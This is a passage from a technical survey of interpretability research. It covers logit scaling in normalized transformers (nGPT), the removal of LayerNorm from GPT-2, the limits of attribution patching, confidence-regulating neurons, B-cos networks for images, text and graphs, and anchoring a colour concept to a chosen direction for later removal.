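The logit factor averaged 60.8. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the right token then needs a cosine of only 0.17, or an angle of 80 degrees, to get a probability of one half if all the other cosines are 0. The model can therefore predict a token confidently even when the hidden state ends far from that token's output vector. The common picture of nGPT as a walk across the sphere towards the next token can obscure this.

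Loshchilov and colleagues interpret the MLP factor $s_\nu$ as a measure of how nonlinear the neurons are, but its learned value depends heavily on training settings. By default, $s_\nu$ and the other MLP factor, $s_u$, both averaged a little over 1. When the factors learned 32 times faster, $s_u$ averaged 2.75 and $s_\nu$ averaged 11.2, while the loss rose by only 0.05%. A large $s_\nu$ may therefore reflect the optimizer's settings more than anything the model needs to compute. Fixing both factors at 1 would avoid this ambiguity.

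### Growth of the logit scale

Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed their recipe because the logit factor grew during training. In their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, the average grew logarithmically after an initial phase, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. The values for individual tokens grew at different rates.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) offers a likely explanation, although it studies ordinary transformers. Suppose the right token has a logit of 2 and the only other candidate has a logit of 0. The right token's probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits raises the probability to 0.982 and lowers the loss to 0.018, even though the model has learned nothing new about the text.

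In general, if $z_i$ are the logits, $p_i$ the probabilities and $y$ the right token, scaling all the logits up changes the loss at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

This is the probability-weighted average logit minus the logit of the correct token. It is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit, so training then favours larger logits. A final normalization prevents the model from enlarging the logits by lengthening the hidden state. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed that normalization without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly.

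In nGPT neither the hidden state nor the output vectors can grow, so the same pressure to scale up the logits would act on $s_z$ instead. Loshchilov and Ginsburg did not test this explanation. The formula also suggests why growth slows. Its value is positive when the right token's logit is below the average, and scaling up the logits then increases the loss. The best scale therefore probably rises only as predictions improve.

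nGPT thus still has magnitude, but in a convenient form: one known scale per vocabulary token. Researchers comparing stages of training still have to account for this scale. If one token's cosine with the hidden state is 0.1 higher than another's, the odds in its favor are about 20 to 1 when both tokens have a scale of 30, and about 400 to 1 when both have a scale of 60.

### No direct test of readability

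No published study appears to compare sparse autoencoders, probes or steering between nGPT and a matched ordinary model, and neither nGPT paper reports such a test. It is therefore unknown whether nGPT's features are easier to find, move or remove. The available statistics are not enough to tell, because a model could have well-conditioned matrices and moderate learning rates and still have tangled features.

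The nearest controlled comparison is *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, which contrasts its purpose with nGPT's. It used small spherical transformers to test how removing vector length affects the transition from memorizing examples to learning a general rule. It looked for a difference between tasks, so the failure on rearrangements counted as evidence as much as the success on modular arithmetic. But it measured learning and did not try to locate or edit a feature.

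A direct test using the public half-billion-parameter nGPT model would take fairly little compute. A fair baseline would have query-key normalization and the same training data. It should also reach the same loss, because a model that predicts better might have cleaner features for reasons unrelated to its geometry.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim gave two reasons for wanting a language model without LayerNorm, besides the problem of attributing logits. Researchers cannot split a model with LayerNorm into separate paths without approximating, and it was unclear whether normalization performed some important computation of its own.

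He started from GPT-2 Small and replaced the number by which LayerNorm divides each hidden state with a constant, the average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so he replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned briefly after each. The first token and the end-of-text marker have outlier norms, so he kept a separate constant for them until near the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The final loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that he fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place.

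In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a training penalty to keep the spread of each hidden state's entries similar across tokens. Cross-entropy loss rose by only 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase.

On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm. Almost all of the difference came from a few sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences containing tokens that never appeared in the web text, the losses were 2.40 and 2.38, respectively. LayerNorm may do little for typical text but still protect a model from large errors on rare inputs.

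Kanavalau and colleagues avoided this failure when they phased out all of GPT-2 XL's internal normalizations together. The model's loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.53 when they kept the final normalization, and 2.65 when they removed it too and penalized hidden states for departing from a fixed scale. They also phased out the internal normalizations while training small models on children's stories, which raised the loss by 0.7–1.5%.

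Baroni and colleagues then examined how the removal had changed the models:

| Measurement | Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of direct logit attribution | GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| Peak norm of the first token's hidden state | GPT-2 Medium | about 3,600 | about 500 |
| Average entropy of predictions | GPT-2 Medium | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Calibration error | GPT-2 Medium | about 0.02 | 0.034 |

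### Why direct logit attribution became exact

Direct logit attribution holds the final normalization factor fixed, so it only approximates a component's true direct effect. The true direct effect is the change in the logit after subtracting the component's output from the final hidden state and normalizing again.

Direct logit attribution and the true direct effect can differ greatly for a small component. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20 and one attention head contributes 0.2 of it. If removing the head also shortens the hidden state by 1%, normalization rescales the entire remaining logit from 19.8 to 19.8/0.99 = 20. The head's true direct effect is then zero, although direct logit attribution gives 0.2.

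In GPT-2 Small, the average error across attention heads was 49% of the average size of the true effects. It was 58% in the copy that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm, the error is necessarily zero because the map from the final hidden state to the logits is linear, so the size of the error with LayerNorm is the more informative result.

The 49% applies to the logit of a single token. Rescaling changes every logit by the same percentage, and if the logits share a large common value, most of the change is an equal shift that doesn't affect the softmax output. The error could be smaller for the difference between two tokens' logits, which researchers often use instead.

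Nobody has measured the error in nGPT. With many more normalizations to freeze, it could be larger than in GPT-2.

### Why attribution patching did not improve

*Activation patching* tests which parts of a model matter for a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, only one of which leads to that answer, such as two versions of a story with the names swapped. The researcher then copies one internal vector from the run that gives the answer into the other run and measures how the output changes. Each vector requires its own run, so the method is slow in a large model.

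Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a faster estimate that uses gradients. If $a$ is the vector in the run to be patched, $a'$ is its replacement, and $f$ is the output measure, the estimated effect is

$$\nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all the vectors at once. Each estimate is accurate only if the output changes almost linearly as the vector moves from $a$ to $a'$.

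Normalization can violate this condition badly. If the patch replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0), the change lies along the original vector. A small step in that direction alters only the vector's length, so the gradient through the normalization is zero in that direction, but the full patch reverses the normalized vector. Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for such reasons.

Baroni and colleagues expected the estimates to improve without LayerNorm. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and patched the hidden state before each block of GPT-2 Small. Averaged over layers, the improvement was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing it made no clear difference.

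The two tools gave different results because they cover different paths through the model. Direct logit attribution covers only the direct path from a component's output to the logits, where the final LayerNorm was the only nonlinear step. Attribution patching also covers every path through the later blocks, where the attention softmax and MLP activation functions are still nonlinear after LayerNorm is removed.

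Other tests found broader problems with the estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. In one case, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, and modified the method to correct for both.

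*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for curvature. It also describes a method that learns the pattern of errors from a few exact measurements and uses it to correct the remaining estimates. These corrections work on existing models, so better attribution patching is a poor reason to change a model's architecture.

The GPT-2 result mildly suggests that nGPT's extra normalizations might add little error beyond that from attention and the MLPs, but one task in one small model can't establish this.

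### Confidence neurons

LayerNorm has at least one function of its own. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied neurons in the last MLP block that have long output weight vectors but hardly favour any token over another. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

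Such a neuron works by lengthening the hidden state. Suppose the state has length 10 and two tokens have logits of 5 and 2. The neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 in a perpendicular direction that the output matrix ignores, so the length rises to 12.5. LayerNorm then divides by a number 25% larger, and the logits fall to 4 and 1.6. The first token still ranks higher, but its odds over the second drop from 20:1 to 11:1.

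Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value, once with the LayerNorm factor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the factor removed a large part of the effect for six confidence neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen ones. They found similar neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In repeated passages, where a model's predictions tend to be very confident, the neurons lowered that confidence and so limited the loss on wrong predictions.

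Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium they examined. Fixing these neurons' activations at their averages changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, because the neurons act through LayerNorm's division. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with lower entropy (less spread-out predictions) and a larger gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Baroni and colleagues doubt that disabling these neurons accounts for all of the overconfidence.

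The common practice of freezing LayerNorm's factor hides the regulation of confidence, because direct logit attribution with a frozen factor attributes almost no effect to these neurons. This qualifies Heimersheim's earlier conclusion that freezing the factor probably hid no important behaviour, which he based on how easily GPT-2 adapted to losing LayerNorm.

nGPT could regulate confidence in a similar way. Its hidden state can't get longer, but a block can move it towards a direction that the output vectors ignore. Normalization then shrinks the rest of the state, and the logits shrink with it. Since all of nGPT's writing vectors have length one, a search for unusually long ones would miss the neurons responsible, and a researcher would have to look at their directions instead. Nobody has reported such a search, or shown that nGPT has directions its output vectors ignore.

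### Fixed lengths or simple addition

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 lets contributions to the logits simply add up, but it also made vector lengths more uniform, as normalizing everything does. The first token's hidden state no longer reached several times the norm of the others. The training penalty encouraged this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty. The first token still received at least 30% of the attention in 45% of heads, down from 55%, so its extreme norm was not the main reason that heads attend to it.

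Removing LayerNorm should also make steering more consistent, as keeping the hidden state at unit length does in nGPT. Without LayerNorm, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the next block's input by a fixed multiple of that vector, whatever the state's length. This is a prediction from the algebra, and later blocks could still respond differently from token to token.

The drawbacks differ more. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss of GPT-2 XL by about 1%, made the GPT-2 models overconfident and has worked so far only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. nGPT models have lower losses than their baselines at up to 30 billion parameters, but they require training from scratch. Removing LayerNorm from an existing model takes much less compute, but it produces a different model from the one people use, and Heimersheim was unsure whether findings would carry over to the original. nGPT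 avoids this problem if the model under study is also the one in use.

GPT-2 without LayerNorm is currently the better choice for a researcher who wants to divide a logit among a model's components, because the division is exact, while nGPT's design makes it harder. nGPT's potential advantage is in controlling edits across layers. The version of GPT-2 that keeps only its final LayerNorm falls between the two. It has simpler internal paths and handles unusual text better, but direct logit attribution remains approximate, and the confidence neurons probably still work.

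## Cosine-similarity layers designed for explanation

Nobody has tested whether nGPT's features are easier to find or edit, but researchers have put unit-length weights into other networks to make them explainable. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the main design, the B-cos network, for classifying images. It is designed to show which parts of the input produced a prediction, not to locate or edit a concept in the hidden state, so the results are only indirectly relevant to nGPT.

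### The B-cos transform

An ordinary neuron takes the dot product of its weight vector $w$ with its input $x$. A B-cos neuron first scales the weight vector to length one, giving $\hat{w}$, and then multiplies the dot product by a power of the absolute cosine similarity:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

The developer chooses the number $B$ before training. At $B = 1$ the extra factor equals 1, so the layer is an ordinary linear layer with unit-norm weight vectors.

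Suppose the input has length 1 and $B = 2$. A neuron whose cosine with the input is 0.9 outputs 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 outputs 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first output is nine times the second, whereas at $B = 1$ it would be three times the second. A larger $B$ suppresses poor matches even more.

B-cos constrains the weights and the way neurons respond, but not the length of the hidden state, so doubling the length of the input still doubles the output. In nGPT, states and weights both have length one, so matrix products are plain cosines with no exponent.

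### An exact linear summary

For any one input, the cosine factor of each neuron is just a number. Multiplying each neuron's unit weight vector by its factor gives a matrix $\tilde{W}(x)$ that produces the layer's output when applied to $x$. A stack of $L$ layers is then a product of such matrices:

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

Here $a_2, \dots, a_L$ are the inputs to the later layers. The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input $x$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the network's output exactly. Each output is therefore a sum with one term per input entry, and these terms are the explanation.

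In an example with $B = 2$, the input (0.6, 0.8) goes to two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so they output 0.36 and 0.64. A neuron in the next layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.991 with those outputs and produces 0.722. Multiplying the rescaled weights of the two layers gives the vector (0.357, 0.635). Its dot product with the input is also 0.722, of which 0.214 comes from the input's first entry and 0.508 from its second.

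The sum is complete only if no layer adds a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the input, so B-cos networks leave biases out. Attention fits this scheme because it outputs a weighted sum of values, and the weights are fixed for a given input. Ordinary networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) also have an exact linear map for each input, apart from their biases, but the B-cos map is meant to be one that people can read.

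An exact sum of contributions still doesn't predict what happens when the input changes. If a neuron has weights (1, 0) and $B = 2$, the input (0.6, 0.8) produces 0.36, all of it from the first entry. But setting the second entry to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 0.6. The second entry was lowering the output by making the input a poorer match for the weights, and the list of contributions leaves this out. Direct logit attribution has the same weakness when it freezes a normalization factor.

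### Why the weights come to resemble patterns

Because $\hat{w}$ has length one, a B-cos neuron's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input point the same way. Training can therefore strengthen the neuron's response to a given input only by turning $\hat{w}$ towards that input, whereas it can strengthen an ordinary neuron's response by lengthening the weight vector.

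Böhle and colleagues combine this limit with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large logit for the right class. The network reaches its maximum output only if the neurons in every layer reach theirs, so training turns the weights towards patterns typical of the class.

A linear neuron often works better when its weights don't align with the pattern it detects. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), the vector that responds to "cat" but not to "happy" points partly away from "cat". A neuron with weights (1, 0) matches "cat" perfectly but also responds to "happy", with an output of 0.6 at $B = 1$, 0.36 at $B = 2$ and 0.13 at $B = 4$. Raising the exponent $B$ weakens this unwanted response, so misaligned weights offer less benefit.

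Böhle and colleagues illustrated this effect, which they call *alignment pressure*, with two simple classification problems in which the same cluster had to be separated from different sets of points. At $B = 1$ the best weights differed between the problems, while at high $B$ they converged on the direction of the shared cluster. Alignment isn't guaranteed, since a neuron in a large network has to respond to many inputs.

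### Image classifiers

In 2022, Böhle and colleagues varied $B$ in a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B = 1$, peaked at 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ and fell to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$. Explanations scored better on the grid pointing game as $B$ rose. In this test, the researchers arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, computed the explanation for one class and measured what share of the positive contributions fell on the image of that class. Spreading contributions evenly would score 11%.

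They then converted four standard architectures and trained them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Compared with the published accuracy of the ordinary versions, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points for one architecture and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the others. Longer training closed the 1.1-point gap. The extra calculations made training and running the networks up to 60% slower.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Eleven B-cos convolutional networks scored 0.2 to 2.0 points below their ordinary counterparts. Most matched or beat ordinary networks trained without biases, so the lack of biases in B-cos networks probably explains much of the gap.

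The B-cos explanations scored 86–93% in the pointing game. Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up gradients while the input changes from a blank baseline to the real image, scored only 21–27% on the ordinary networks but 43–63% on the B-cos networks. A good part of the improvement therefore comes from the networks themselves, not only from a better explanation method. The test is favourable, though, because the grids contain images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. GradCAM, a coarser method that explains only part of a network, also did well.

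Smaller vision transformers lost more accuracy relative to their ordinary counterparts, with losses ranging from 10.3 points for the smallest to 0.7 for the largest. Adding four convolutional layers at the front reduced these losses to 5.3 and 0.1 points and raised pointing scores from 70–75% to about 87% on 2 × 2 grids, where chance is 25%. Böhle and colleagues got the best results when they kept the query, key and value calculations as ordinary linear maps, so alignment pressure did not apply to the part of the network that determines where the model attends.

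Exact explanations were sometimes hard to read. Some networks had learned to use the edges of the image, which are always present, to add a similar amount to every class's logit, and then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. Their explanations highlighted the edges, which was accurate but unhelpful. Changing the training targets to reward positive evidence for the right class fixed this.

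### Converted language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text in *B-cos LM*. They started from pretrained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models, which are fairly small transformers that read a whole text at once. They removed the biases and the activation function in the final classifier, and replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers at $B = 1.5$. Fine-tuning then trained the models to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech, and adapted them to the new layers at the same time.

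One test, called comprehensiveness, hides the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how many percentage points the probability of the predicted class falls. The B-cos explanations of BERT scored 64 on news, 75 on reviews and 60 on hate speech, while the best explanations of the ordinary model scored 52, 58 and 45. But these are different models, and one may be more sensitive to missing words. A fairer comparison applies all the methods to the B-cos model, where its own explanations beat the best alternative by 6, 5 and 15 points.

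A second test joins two texts from different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right one, with 50% expected by chance. The B-cos explanations of BERT scored 88%, 70% and 78%, compared with 84%, 71% and 67% for the best explanations of ordinary BERT. With RoBERTa on news topics, an existing method scored 90% and B-cos scored 87%. B-cos explanations are usually but not always more faithful to the model on these measures.

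Wang and colleagues also asked five graduate students to rate explanations of 50 predictions. The students rated the B-cos explanations significantly higher than those from three other methods, both for how easy they were to follow and for how well they matched human reasoning. These ratings add little to the evidence on faithfulness, because an explanation can score well on both measures without describing what the model did.

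Accuracy fell by one or two points on news and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Twenty rounds of general training on Wikipedia before the fine-tuning reduced the drop on reviews to 2.3 points but required much more computing. Explaining 100 film reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest alternative tested.

All of these models assign a text to one of a few classes. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, so their results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a chatbot would lose.

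### Graph networks

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the B-cos transform to graph neural networks, which work on data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node repeatedly adds its neighbours' vectors to its own and transforms the result. Because addition is linear, the exact summary still holds and gives each node's contribution.

The three explanation benchmarks have known correct explanations. In one, the label depends on which of two five-node shapes is attached to a random graph. The score is the number of nodes in both the given and correct explanations, divided by the number in either, so picking four of the five correct nodes and one wrong one scores 4/6. With $B = 2$, the B-cos networks scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91 on the three benchmarks, while the best alternatives scored 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63. A B-cos explanation took about a millisecond,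 compared with 61–78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients.

The B-cos networks predicted worse than the ordinary network on two datasets, better on one, and matched it on the other three. Their F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.72 rather than 0.80 on one real chemical dataset and 0.73 rather than 0.79 on another. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, it was 0.93 rather than 0.86.

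Groß and colleagues point out that an explanation's overlap with a known answer measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. A network could predict the right label in an unintended way, and an accurate explanation of how it did so would then score badly. They rely on the exact sum for faithfulness, so it matters that the sum describes a single prediction and not how that prediction would change if the graph were changed.

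### Unit weights or alignment pressure

B-cos networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways, of which nGPT shares only the unit-length weights. The CIFAR-10 experiment separates the effect of these weights from that of the exponent fairly well. Every network in it had unit-length weights, including the one with $B = 1$, yet the explanations improved substantially as $B$ rose, so unit length alone was evidently not enough to produce the better explanations.

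In networks with normalization layers it may not even be necessary. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted pretrained image models and explained why the length of a weight vector often makes no difference. If a normalization layer follows, it divides by the typical size of the outputs, so multiplying all the weights by 10 changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{BatchNorm}(10\,y) = \mathrm{BatchNorm}(y)$$

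BatchNorm is a standard layer that rescales each output using its variation across many inputs. Not every B-cos layer is followed by BatchNorm, but Arya and colleagues left all the weights at their natural lengths and still got explanations about as good as those of B-cos models trained from scratch. When they rewrote a pretrained network in B-cos form with $B = 1$, it computed the same function as before and had poor explanations. The explanations became readable after they raised $B$ to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned the network.

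The ablations by Wang and colleagues, on BERT and hate speech, point the same way. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 80.8 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| B-cos, $B = 1$ | 78.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| B-cos, $B = 1.5$ | 78.6 | 59.7 | 77.6 |
| B-cos, $B = 1.5$, usual cross-entropy loss | 79.0 | 49.2 | 79.2 |
| B-cos, $B = 1.5$, biases and final activation kept | 77.7 | 52.2 | 74.3 |

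Going from ordinary BERT to $B = 1$ raises comprehensiveness by 12 points, but this step also removes biases and changes the loss. At $B = 1.5$, going back to the usual loss lowers comprehensiveness by 10 points, so the loss could account for most of the gain. The pointing score doesn't improve until $B$ exceeds 1. Neither measure shows a clear benefit from unit-length weights.

In the graph experiments, better explanations at higher $B$ could come from a more capable network as well as from better-aligned weights. Groß and colleagues use no activation functions, so at $B = 1$ their transforms are linear and the networks are too simple for some of the tasks. Raising $B$ to 2 increased the F1 score on one chemical dataset from 0.58 to 0.70.

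nGPT corresponds to $B = 1$ as far as its weights are concerned, and it uses the usual language-modelling loss. The B-cos results therefore give little reason to expect nGPT's predictions to be easier to explain. They suggest that a designer who wants readable weights should reward alignment directly. Unit length still has a role in B-cos networks without normalization layers, where training could otherwise get a larger output by lengthening the weights.

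### Instability at high B

Raising a small cosine to a power above 1 makes it much smaller. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 randomly chosen unit weight vectors, a typical cosine is 1/32. The layer's output is about as long as its input at $B = 1$, but about 18 times shorter at $B = 2$. Nine consecutive layers with $B = 2$ would shrink the signal by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

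In the CIFAR-10 networks of Böhle and colleagues, the signal faded to zero as they raised $B$, and training stalled. To fix this, they multiplied every layer's output by a constant, about 89 at $B = 2$, and scaled the final output back down. nGPT needs its learned multipliers for a similar reason. The larger vision transformers also diverged early in training until the researchers made the warm-up five times longer, though they did not attribute the divergence to $B$.

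In language models, a high $B$ damaged both accuracy and explanations. Wang and colleagues varied it in BERT on hate speech, in separate runs from the ablations:

| $B$ | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 |
| 1.25 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 77.3 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| 2.25 | 70.4 | 35.8 | 76.7 |
| 2.5 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 |

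Mild alignment pressure brings nearly all the benefit. Above $B = 2$, the explanations concentrate on a few words and give the rest scores close to zero, which makes the ranking of the low-scoring words unreliable. Wang and colleagues think this is why comprehensiveness falls. The near-zero scores also make the pointing score numerically unstable, because it divides by a total that can be close to zero.

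The high-$B$ models also relied more on misleading shortcuts. Of the test texts containing the word "black", 49% were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, the B-cos model with $B = 1.5$ classified 57% and the one with $B = 2.5$ classified 74%. The explanations can help a developer notice such a shortcut, but here the B-cos design also increased the model's reliance on it.

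### Explaining an input and editing a concept

An input explanation might show that the word "awful" contributed most to a negative verdict on a film, but not whether the model has a direction for negative sentiment or what removing that direction would do. The linear summary can help in searching for such directions because it applies to any neuron as well as to the final output. Böhle and colleagues used it to show what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to, and found some for wheels, faces, eyes and watermarks. They picked these examples from strongly activated neurons and did not count comparable neurons in an ordinary network, so it is unclear whether B-cos made such neurons more common.

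Two later methods build on this. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) selects the internal features of a B-cos network that are most informative about a class. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values, then predicts the class by a vote among those images' labels. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which supply the concepts. The linear summary then gives each concept's exact contribution to every logit and shows where in the image the concept came from. *FaCT* is closer to what researchers want from an explanation of a language model, since it connects an internal concept to both the input and the output.

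Knowing a concept's contribution is not enough to predict the effect of an edit. Suppose a neuron with $B = 2$ receives an input of length 1 at a cosine of 0.3, and so outputs 0.09. The linear summary gives the neuron's direction a weight of 0.3, which suggests that adding 0.1 along that direction would raise the output by 0.03. The actual increase is 0.065, because the edit also aligns the input more closely with the neuron's direction. Anyone steering a B-cos network must therefore rerun it to learn the effect, as with an ordinary transformer.

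## Experiments that place a concept on the hypersphere during training

Researchers usually search for a concept's direction after training, and they may find only some of the directions that carry it. In Fraser and Wielopolski's *Sparse Concept Anchoring*, the developer chooses a direction before training, and extra penalties in the loss push the network to represent the concept there. The hidden vectors have length one, so the experiments directly test concept removal on a hypersphere, though only in very small networks.

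### The penalties

The main experiments use an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. An encoder turns the colour into a vector with four or five entries, the network scales this vector to length one to give $\hat z$, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from $\hat z$. The basic loss is the mean squared error over the three colour channels.

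The training loss includes up to five penalties. Here $v$ is the chosen direction, $D$ is a set of reserved coordinates and $B$ is the number of colours in a batch.

| Penalty | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | $\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}$ | all examples | spreads vectors over the sphere |
| Anchor | $1 - \hat z \cdot v$ | labelled examples | pulls a concept towards $v$ |
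| Subspace | $\sum_{i \notin D} \hat z_i^2$ | labelled examples | pulls a concept into the coordinates in $D$ |
| Anti-anchor | $\max(0, \hat z \cdot v)$ | all examples | pushes vectors away from a direction |
| Anti-subspace | $\sum_{i \in D} \hat z_i^2$ | all examples | clears the coordinates in $D$ |

The exponent of 100 makes the separation penalty negligible for all but near-duplicates. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, and two with a cosine of 0.9 contribute 0.00003. For the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and $v$ = (1, 0, 0, 0), the anchor penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the anti-subspace penalty for the first coordinate is 0.36.

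Because $\hat z$ has unit length, an anchor penalty of zero means that $\hat z$ equals $v$ and every other coordinate is zero, so the vector cannot hold a second copy of the concept. This works for a colour that is simply red. But a token's hidden state in a language model has to represent many things at once, so it could align with an anchor only partly, and the rest of the state could still hold other traces of the concept.

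### Labels and schedules

The label for "red" was deliberately unreliable. Each time a colour with channels $(r, g, b)$ came up in training, it received the label with probability

$$0.08\left[r\left(1 - \tfrac{g}{2} - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8$$

Pure red therefore received the label 8% of the time, and orange (1, 0.5, 0) received it 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples in a run had the label, or about 0.09%.

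The examples repeat a grid of only 512 colours, which makes that share less remarkable. Each colour appeared nearly 190 times, and pure red alone would have received about 15 labels. Text is far more varied, so the same share of labels might cover a concept in language much less thoroughly.

The method also needs tuning. Fraser and Wielopolski varied the weight of each penalty over the 1,500 training steps and could not find fixed weights that worked well. They set these schedules by hand while watching how the arrangement of the colours changed.

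### Suppressing red

The first design, called *anchored*, uses a four-dimensional sphere. All its penalties are attractive except the separation term. One penalty pulls red towards (1, 0, 0, 0). Another, which uses about 108 further labels, pulls vivid colours into the plane of the first two coordinates, where they form a colour wheel. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 copies with different random seeds.

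They then suppressed red by projecting out its direction. Pure red is encoded at $v$, so the projection leaves a vector of zeros, and the decoder's output depends only on its biases (its learned constants). If the biases produce mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each of red's three channels is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error should be $0.5^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}$.

In the selected model, the error rose from 0.000 to 0.284. To two decimal places, the errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not change. Fraser and Wielopolski call 0.25 a theoretical bound, but the measured error exceeds it, so the bound is better seen as an estimate that depends on the decoder's constants. In two other designs, the error rose by 0.21 and 0.23.

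Projection degraded orange somewhat and red a great deal, as one would want. It moves a vector by its concept score, so if the decoder is roughly linear, the rebuilt colour moves in proportion to that score and the squared error grows with the square of the score. Fraser and Wielopolski compared the errors with the square of each colour's similarity to red, which they calculated from hue, saturation and brightness. They found an $R^2$ of 0.99, meaning that the fitted relationship explained 99% of the variation in the errors.

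Cyan was probably unchanged because, in the method's general formula, the strength of the edit depends on the positive part of the concept score, so a vector pointing away from red does not move. The next experiment suggests that cyan lay almost exactly opposite red. If so, a full projection would have reduced it to zeros as well.

### Deleting red from the weights

Here, weight ablation zeroes the encoder weights and bias that produce the first coordinate, and the decoder weights that multiply it. Normalization then scales the remaining coordinates to unit length. Suppose the encoder's output for red is (2, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03) before normalization. Without the first entry, its length is 0.037 and normalization turns it into (0, 0.53, −0.27, 0.80), so the three small entries that had almost no effect before ablation now determine the colour.

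Fraser and Wielopolski predict the error by assuming that red turns into a random colour, with each channel uniform between 0 and 1. The averages of $(1-r)^2$, $g^2$ and $b^2$ are then all $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the expected error is also

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right] = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In the anchored model, ablation raised the error by 0.33 for red, but also by 0.34 for its opposite, cyan. Nothing in training had stopped the network from using the negative half of red's coordinate for cyan. Deleting the weights removes both halves, whereas suppression can treat them differently.

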